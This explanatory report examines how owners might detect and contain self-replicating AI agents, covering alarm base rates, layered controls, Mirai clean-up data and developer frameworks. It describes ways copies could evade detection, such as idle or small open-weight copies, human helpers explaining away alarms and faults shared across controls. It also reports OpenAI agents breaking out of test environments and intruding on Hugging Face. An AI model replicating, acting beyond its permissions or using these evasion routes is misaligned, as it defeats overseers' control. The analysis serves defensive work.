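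A detector whose alarms are usually false can still be useful if each alarm takes little time to check. A company with 10,000 large transfers a day would get about ten alarms a day and, on average, one real case every ten days. At 15 minutes per alarm, one employee could check a day's alarms in two and a half hours. A cloud provider with ten million transfers a day would get 10,000 alarms and need more than 300 people working eight-hour days to check them.

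Combining signs helps if they are independent. Suppose the company also checks whether a model server starts at the destination, and that one starts after 90% of unauthorized transfers but only 1% of false alarms. About 89 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, so almost half the alarms would be correct. But people who move a model legitimately usually do so to run it. If a server started after half the false alarms, fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

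Fingerprint searches can also produce mostly false alarms when stolen models are rare. If 1 in 1,000 public AI services ran a stolen model, and a method detected 40% of those services but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, only about 4% of the services it flagged would be running the stolen model. Planted credentials largely avoid this problem because they produce so few false alarms.

### Would anyone notice 100 gigabytes?

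Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly thinks the size of large models would give replicators away. In remarks to The Guardian repeated by Futurism, he compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every hacked host to walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain."

Air and colleagues doubt that defenders would recognize the signs of copying in time. Their agents moved the weights with several tools and set up each copy differently, so no single pattern would match them all. Large transfers and new model servers are also routine in AI work. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take days to discover an intrusion.

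For that last point, Air and colleagues used a median of 10 days from a 2024 report by Mandiant, Google's security company. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. The affected companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and heard from outsiders in the rest. Kutscher also warns that many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of a transfer may be gone by the time someone discovers a long intrusion.

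Fourteen days is long enough for 336 successive copies at an hour each. Even if copies doubled only every 28 hours, as the TV boxes did, one could become 4,096 in that time, assuming every attempt worked. But Mandiant's 14-day median covers intruders in general, most of whom don't need to move 119 gigabytes, so it may overstate how long a replicator with a large model would go unnoticed.

O'Reilly's argument is strongest for an ordinary office network, where a transfer of that size to an unfamiliar machine would stand out if anyone was watching. But such networks rarely have GPUs that could run the model. The machines a large replicator needs are mostly in places where Palisade's point about routine transfers applies. Smaller models weaken O'Reilly's case further, since 9 gigabytes holds little more than an hour of high-quality video.

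### Discovery in the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how long a well-equipped company can take to discover what its own agents are doing, although it wasn't a case of self-replication. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to July 11–13 (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI first announced this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

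*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

The delay is much longer if measured from the first warning signs. The behavior behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them.

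Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis in August. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The account of the earlier weeks therefore relies on OpenAI's own report.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also states that the agents had been working under reduced safeguards, and that the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. If OpenAI is right, it already had a way to detect the activity but wasn't using it where these agents ran.

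### Copies that stay small, slow or idle

Faulty copies don't hide, but they can look normal because an authorized parent makes them with its usual tools, between machines that exchange files every day. Planted credentials won't catch these copies, which have no reason to try stolen logins. The best test is to compare the running copies with a list of authorized ones. Any running copy missing from the list is either unauthorized or was left off by mistake, and the owner will want to know in either case.

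Selection can make a detector less effective even if the copies don't plan to evade it. Suppose half the copies move large files and half move small ones, and in each generation the owner removes 99% of the large-file copies and 50% of the small-file copies. The detector catches about 75% of all copies in the first generation but only 51% in the next, because almost all the survivors move small files. The programs in Avida got past Ofria's test in much the same way. An owner who measures the detector only once, on typical copies, will overestimate how well it works later.

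Unauthorized activity need not look unusual, because a copy that is deliberately evading detection can behave like ordinary software. Doing so limits its ability or speed. A small model, for example, is easier to move unnoticed but less capable. An idle copy produces no GPU activity or network traffic, so only a disk search would find it. The search could identify a stolen closed model by its hash, but an idle open-weight model looks like any other download.

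Even slow copying soon produces a large population. If every copy makes one more each month and owners find and remove 10% of all copies each month, the population still grows by 80% a month. One copy becomes more than 1,100 in a year. To shrink the population, the owners would have to remove more than half of all copies every month. Slow growth still gives defenders time to improve their detectors, and they need only one copy to study how the others might look.

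An unauthorized copy with human help may go completely undetected. Someone who runs a model on a gaming computer at home owns both the machine and the network, so nobody else is in a position to notice the files or the model server. A helper inside a company can also explain away an alarm, because security staff often close a case once a colleague says the transfer was theirs. Requiring a second employee to confirm the explanation would make this harder. The helper's purchases and electricity use outside the company are still visible, but a gaming computer uses about as much power running a model as running a game.

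### An alarm without the power to act

A tripwire that detects every copy the moment it starts will not slow the population's growth if only the machines' owners can stop the copies and none of them do. Sophos was in a similar position when it logged millions of WannaCry attacks from machines it had no authority to clean.

The right to act against unauthorized copies is usually divided among several parties. A model provider can close an account within minutes, and a cloud provider can switch off a rented server. A developer that recognizes its stolen model on someone else's server can only ask the owner or the hosting company to remove it, or go to court. Unless the developer has arranged in advance whom to contact and what evidence they will accept, the copies keep multiplying while it finds out.

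Acting automatically removes that delay but makes false alarms more harmful. In the base-rate example, a system that blocked every suspicious transfer would stop about 100 legitimate ones for each unauthorized one. Pausing a transfer for an hour is more tolerable, because it barely inconveniences a legitimate user and gives someone time to check. Erasing a server on the same evidence would mostly destroy legitimate users' work.

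## Using the controls together

Every control misses some copies, so an owner who wants to limit replication will usually combine several. An added control helps less if the copies that get past the others also tend to get past it.

### When layers multiply

Suppose three controls each miss 10% of unauthorized copies. If their failures are independent, a copy's chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose the controls are three checks in the same harness file, and the 10% they miss are copies whose parent left that file out. Those copies get past every check, so the three together still miss 10%.

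Many combinations fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of copies that one common fault carries past every control, and *q* the chance that any other copy gets past a particular control. Then *n* controls together miss a share of

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*^*n*.

If *s* is 1% and each control misses 10% by itself, *q* is about 9.1% and three controls together miss about 1.07%, more than ten times the figure for independent controls. A fourth control lowers this only to about 1.01%, and no number of further controls brings it below 1%, so the owner would do better to fix the common fault than to add more controls.

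Some controls that look like separate layers are parts of one control. Encrypted weights stay secret only if the hardware's attestation is accurate and the key server releases the key only to the right machines. A failure of either part exposes the weights, so if each fails independently 10% of the time, the combination fails 19% of the time.

An owner can test whether the three controls fail independently by running the same 1,000 unauthorized test copies against all of them. If each control misses 10% of the copies, about one copy should get past all three when the failures are independent, and about 100 when a single edit removes every check. The result holds only for the kind of copy tested. Failures caused by random copying errors come closest to being independent. Variants that have survived selection may have inherited traits that got their ancestors past the existing controls, and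 those traits may also work against a new one. An agent that deliberately evades controls will look for a fault they share.

### Controls that fail together

Controls at the same enforcement point often share a weakness. The table splits outside services into those the developer runs, those other companies run, and network equipment, because different people manage each group.

| Enforcement point | Controls there | What can defeat them together |
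|---|---|---|
| The copy | Written instruction, trained refusal, generation count, license check in the harness | Replacing the harness and the model |
| The host | Signature check, protected memory, chip license | Moving to a machine without these features |
| The developer's services | Key server, quota, license for each copy | One administrator account that can change all three |
| Other companies' services | Identity check, spending cap, account closure | Using hardware that needs no account |
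| Network equipment | Cap on outgoing data, alert on large transfers | Switching to a small model |

An owner gains more from one control in each of several rows than from several controls in the same row. Dividing permissions among teams also helps. If the security team runs the key server, the cluster's administrators set the quota, and the network team sets the cap on outgoing data, an agent with one team's credentials can't change the other two controls.

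Multiplying the controls' miss rates gives a realistic estimate of their combined miss rate mainly for faulty copies and for agents that need a particular closed model. Other agents can avoid all the controls at once by moving their prompt and notes to a small open-weight model on a helper's home computer.

### Removing copies faster than they multiply

Even a combination that lets many copies through can be enough if owners remove them quickly. Let *d* be the number of days a population takes to double when nobody removes any copies, and *h* the number of days owners take to remove half of any group of copies. After *t* days, one copy has become, on average,

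2^(*t*/*d* − *t*/*h*)

copies. The population shrinks only if *h* is smaller than *d*. Anthropic's report on household devices makes the same point in words: a slow network of infected devices can keep growing if each infects enough others, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

Controls that block copying lengthen *d*, and clean-up shortens *h*, so the two kinds support each other. Suppose a replicator would double every day without controls, and owners take 3.8 days to remove half its copies. Three independent controls that each block half of all copying attempts let one attempt in eight through. Doubling then takes eight days, and the population shrinks. If the same attempts get past all three controls, half of all attempts succeed, so doubling takes two days and the population grows.

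A replicator can also try to lengthen *h* by hiding, but this usually slows its copying. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic expects this trade-off to favor defenders.

### What the Mirai clean-up measured

The best evidence on how fast owners can clean household devices comes from Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. The nonprofit Shadowserver sent the provider a daily list of infected addresses. The provider could then put a customer's connection in a walled garden, a quarantine that allowed access to only 41 internet domains and showed a page explaining how to clean the device.

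The researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. They also followed customers outside the randomized trial. The last column of the table gives the value of *h* that each 14-day result implies if removal is steady.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected | Implied *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine with a clearer message | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 3.8 days |
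| Quarantine with the standard message (not randomized) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours | 4.6 days |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 6.6 days |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 7.2 days |
| Business customers, no notice (not randomized) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 11.2 days |

At Mirai's clean-up rate (*h* = 3.8 days), a replicator that doubles daily would grow from one copy to about 1,300 in two weeks, while one that doubles weekly would shrink to about a third of its starting size. Anthropic expects early replicators to "replicate over days", according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026). It estimated that preparing one new host from TV boxes would take between 28 and 150 hours. The break-even point is about 92 hours, so clean-up at this rate would stop the slowest of these replicators but not the fastest.

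The figure of 92% cleaned within 14 days covers 40 quarantined customers of one provider, three of whom were still infected. *Anthropic предупреждает*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, wrongly applies it to the whole Mirai botnet. With a sample that small, the true share cleaned could plausibly be from 80% to 97%, which puts *h* between about three and six days.

Removal also slowed over time. In the quarantined group, half the infections were gone after 26 hours and 88% after five days, but only another 4% disappeared in the next nine days. If 8% of devices were never cleaned, copies of a replicator on them would keep making more, and about one in 12 of the new copies would land on another such device. Even a replicator that doubles weekly without clean-up would then recover after an initial fall and double every two or three months. Çetin and colleagues don't show that the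 last three infections were permanent, but an owner who extrapolates from the first few days would overestimate how many infections clean-up would remove.

A provider also can't quarantine infections it doesn't know about. On a typical day, Shadowserver's list included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers saw with a darknet, a block of unused internet addresses that records unsolicited traffic. If the provider quarantined that tenth and the rest recovered at the no-notice rate, about 76% would be clean after 14 days and *h* would be close to seven days.

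Most customers in the no-notice group recovered, at least partly because Mirai is stored only in a device's working memory and is erased when the device restarts. A replicator that carries its own weights would need to keep several gigabytes of files, and if it saved them to permanent storage, it could start again after a restart. Çetin and colleagues expected clean-up rates to fall as malware for household devices became more persistent.

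In the laboratory, most of the vulnerable devices that the researchers cleaned and reconnected caught Mirai again within an hour. But only 5% of the customers quarantined with the standard message showed signs of reinfection in the five months after the clean-up. Some had disconnected or reset their devices, yet many customers who received no notice also stayed clean, and Çetin and colleagues could not explain why. It would be risky to assume that reinfection would be as rare with a replicator that can look for another way in.

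*A Visit to the Crime Scene*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives a lower clean-up rate for Mirai, between 60% and 76%. Noroozian agrees in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantine works but calls it costly. The provider has to staff a help desk and risks losing angry customers, while much of the benefit goes to the people the infected devices would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues found that only a fraction of providers had walled gardens, and suggested that governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

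### Three settings

Which controls remain, and who can remove a copy, depends on where the copies are and how they got their weights.

| | Inside the developer's data center | Stolen closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and key server | Work if set up in advance | Work only if the thief took encrypted weights | Don't apply |
| Quotas and caps on outgoing data | Apply to every machine the developer manages | Too late for the stolen files | Don't apply to public downloads |
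| Recognizing the model | A list of approved copies exposes extra ones | A match is strong evidence of theft | A match is almost no evidence of misuse |
| Limits on accounts and processors | The developer sets them | Cloud providers and other hosts set them | Cloud providers set them, but home computers are exempt |
| Removal | The developer can switch the copies off | Each host's owner has to act | Each host's owner has to act |

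Inside its own data center, a developer can use nearly every control. Anthropic (2026) still publishes a list of security plans from October 2024, which it described as non-binding. They included granting temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, allowing only approved software on company computers, and planting fake model weights to expose intruders. These measures are in different rows of the table of enforcement points, so they could fail independently. But one company runs them all, and a mistaken exemption for research systems or an agent with broad permissions could weaken several at once.

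Most of those controls do not work on a stolen closed model, but it still needs suitable hardware. Watkins, an expert interviewed by Live Science, said that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. However, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a small cluster to run.

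A one-terabyte model, about the size of the largest open models, would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Households and most offices don't have the hardware to run such a model. But at $1.50 an hour per GPU, the hardware would cost about $470 a day, which a thief with a modest budget could easily afford. Limits on large models therefore depend on the companies that own or rent out clusters noticing what runs on them.

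The developer also can't prove that a stolen model is gone. Barnett notes that ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions, so even an honest developer would struggle to show that it had deleted every copy. If only a few people have the stolen weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

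For an open-weight model, control depends almost entirely on the hosts and on how quickly copies are removed. Barnett concludes that once a dangerous model is public and small enough to run on unmonitored clusters, it may be effectively impossible to stop people from running it. An autonomous version would be even harder to shut down. He cites a RAND study of extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and says even these might not work.

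He therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model. They would gather large clusters into monitored data centers, track where new chips go, and encourage small customers to rent computing power remotely instead of buying it. The plan aims to restrain AI development, and controlling copies would be a side effect. It would make unexplained model servers easier to find on powerful hardware. It would not cover a 9-gigabyte model on household devices, and monitoring every machine that can run a small model would be far more expensive and intrusive.

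### What developers and governments require

The Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of researchers and industry figures have endorsed since 2017, call for strict controls on AI systems designed to replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their number. In March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao went further at a meeting in Beijing, stating that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement is not binding and does not specify how approval would be recorded or checked.

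Developers' frameworks have moved the other way. Palisade's account of how Anthropic downgraded self-replication matches an objection in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also noted that the first policy aimed at containment, which includes stopping a model from copying itself out, while the 2024 version dealt only with security against theft. Many measures serve both purposes, but those that only prevent break-ins don't contain an agent that already has permission to work inside the company.

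Anthropic's summaries of its three policy updates in April and May 2026 cover AI research, outside review, and chemical and biological weapons. They do not mention restoring replication as a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, reached version 3.4 on July 8.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked replication under the broader category of model autonomy. Palisade reports that the second version, from April 2025, moved replication to a research category.

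Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold and added one for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. A model could reach the new threshold without being able to replicate, and a simple model that can replicate might never reach it.

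The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists self-replication as one of seven areas of risk. It uses a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for what the lab considers intolerable. These lines guide evaluations but do not require any particular control on copies.

Dropping replication as a separate threshold would leave out agents that copy themselves with ordinary permissions, and small models that are dangerous because of their number. There is still a reasonable case for dropping it, since a replicator that can do little else may be a nuisance, and a framework that already restricts models with dangerous cyber skills will cover many of the agents able to break into new hosts. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* argues that companies should at least test for the ability to enable worms. In its survey, experts' median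 estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled if that ability was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release rules and safeguards would help.

Legislation mostly sets general duties. A recital in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions models that copy themselves as an example of systemic risk, but recitals explain the law without imposing duties. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but lets them choose the controls. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. Neither law requires signed weights, a quota on copies or a license for each copy, and neither gives a developer the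 right to remove copies from other people's machines.

A British law unrelated to AI may do more to protect household devices. Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has banned manufacturers from selling connected consumer products with common default passwords, which Mirai used to spread. Products without such passwords are harder for a replicator to enter, but the ban doesn't affect devices people had already bought.
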